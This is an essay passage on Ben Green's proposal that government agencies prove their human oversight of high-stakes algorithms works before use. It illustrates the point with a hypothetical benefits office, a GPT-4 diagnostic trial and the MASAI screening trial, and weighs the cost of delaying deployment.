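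### Should an institution prove that its oversight works?

Appeals, audits and planted cases all place some burden on people the system has already affected or is about to affect. Green would require the institution to do more before it starts using the system. He proposes replacing laws that merely require a human reviewer with two-stage "institutional oversight" of high-stakes government algorithms.

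An agency would first write a report on whether it should use an algorithm for the decision at all. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the software was, and Green notes that many campaigners would include facial recognition and predictive policing among them. For other uses, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how far it can trust the algorithm. To trust it, the agency would need rigorous tests on the actual task, a sound measure of the outcome, and access to the code and training data. The standards would be higher when mistakes would do more harm.

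| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

The benefits office makes more than one kind of decision. Whether a claimant earned more than the limit in March is mostly a matter of fact and rules, so the model might help people choose which claims to check. Deciding whether to stop a payment to someone about to lose her home requires discretion, and a model whose flags are 72% wrong should play no part in it.

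If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that they can. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public first, because these are quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would do the job. The agency could adopt the system only if the results suggested that it would improve decisions and that staff could oversee it as expected. Tests of the software alone would not be enough. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 92%, so a hospital that looked only at that score would have expected far too much improvement from giving doctors access to it.

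The agency would then publish its report and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on how they intend to use surveillance technology and then get the council's approval before using it. The example shows such a procedure is possible, but not that it leads to better systems. An elected council might also approve a system that treats an unpopular minority badly, which is one reason to keep firm prohibitions and the courts.

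If the benefits office had followed this procedure, it would have discovered the 45% catch rate before sending any letters. A test with 100 wrong flags and 50 correct ones would take about 113 hours at 45 minutes a file. The office would first have to run the vendor's software on old claims, but the test would put no claimant at risk.

#### The cost of waiting

One objection to Green's requirements is that proof takes time, and people suffer from bad human decisions in the meantime. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict some outcomes more accurately and consistently than officials do. An agency with a slow, biased manual process could use his requirements as an excuse to keep it.

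MASAI partly supports the objection. The trial began in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. Screening found 76 fewer cancers in the standard-reading group, and some women in that group might have benefited from earlier treatment. But nobody knew in 2021 that the new procedure would do better. It might have missed more of the dangerous cancers, and if every clinic had adopted it at once, there would have been no comparison group to reveal the problem.

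The trial also shows that a system can be tested without withholding it from everyone, since half of the women had AI-supported screening from the start. The invitation letters explained the study, and 172 women declined to take part. A benefits office could likewise use the model to choose half of its checks for six months, use its existing method for the other half, and delay any penalty until a second person had investigated.

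If the invented office waits six months, it misses about 350 overpayments but avoids wrongly pursuing about 495 people, assuming review catches 45% of wrong flags. These harms aren't equal, because the office can often recover an overpayment later but may not be able to undo an eviction. If review caught 82% of wrong flags, waiting would spare only 162 people, and the case for delay would be weaker.

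Green replies that rejecting an algorithm doesn't have to mean keeping the current process. The office could send reminders about reporting a new job, simplify its forms or hire more caseworkers. But this answer is incomplete because agencies often reject a proposal and then do none of these things. A fairer rule would apply the same test to the existing process. The office could plant wrong flags among claims that caseworkers select by hand. It may find that caseworkers miss just as many of these as they do with the algorithm, in which case delaying the algorithm would protect nobody.

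The standard of proof should also depend on what happens when the system is wrong. After a short trial, the office could start using a model that only decides which claimants receive a reminder, and monitor it for problems. But if a model can lead to a stopped payment, the office should have to show that caseworkers catch its errors before using it, and should lose the right to use it if later tests show that they no longer do.
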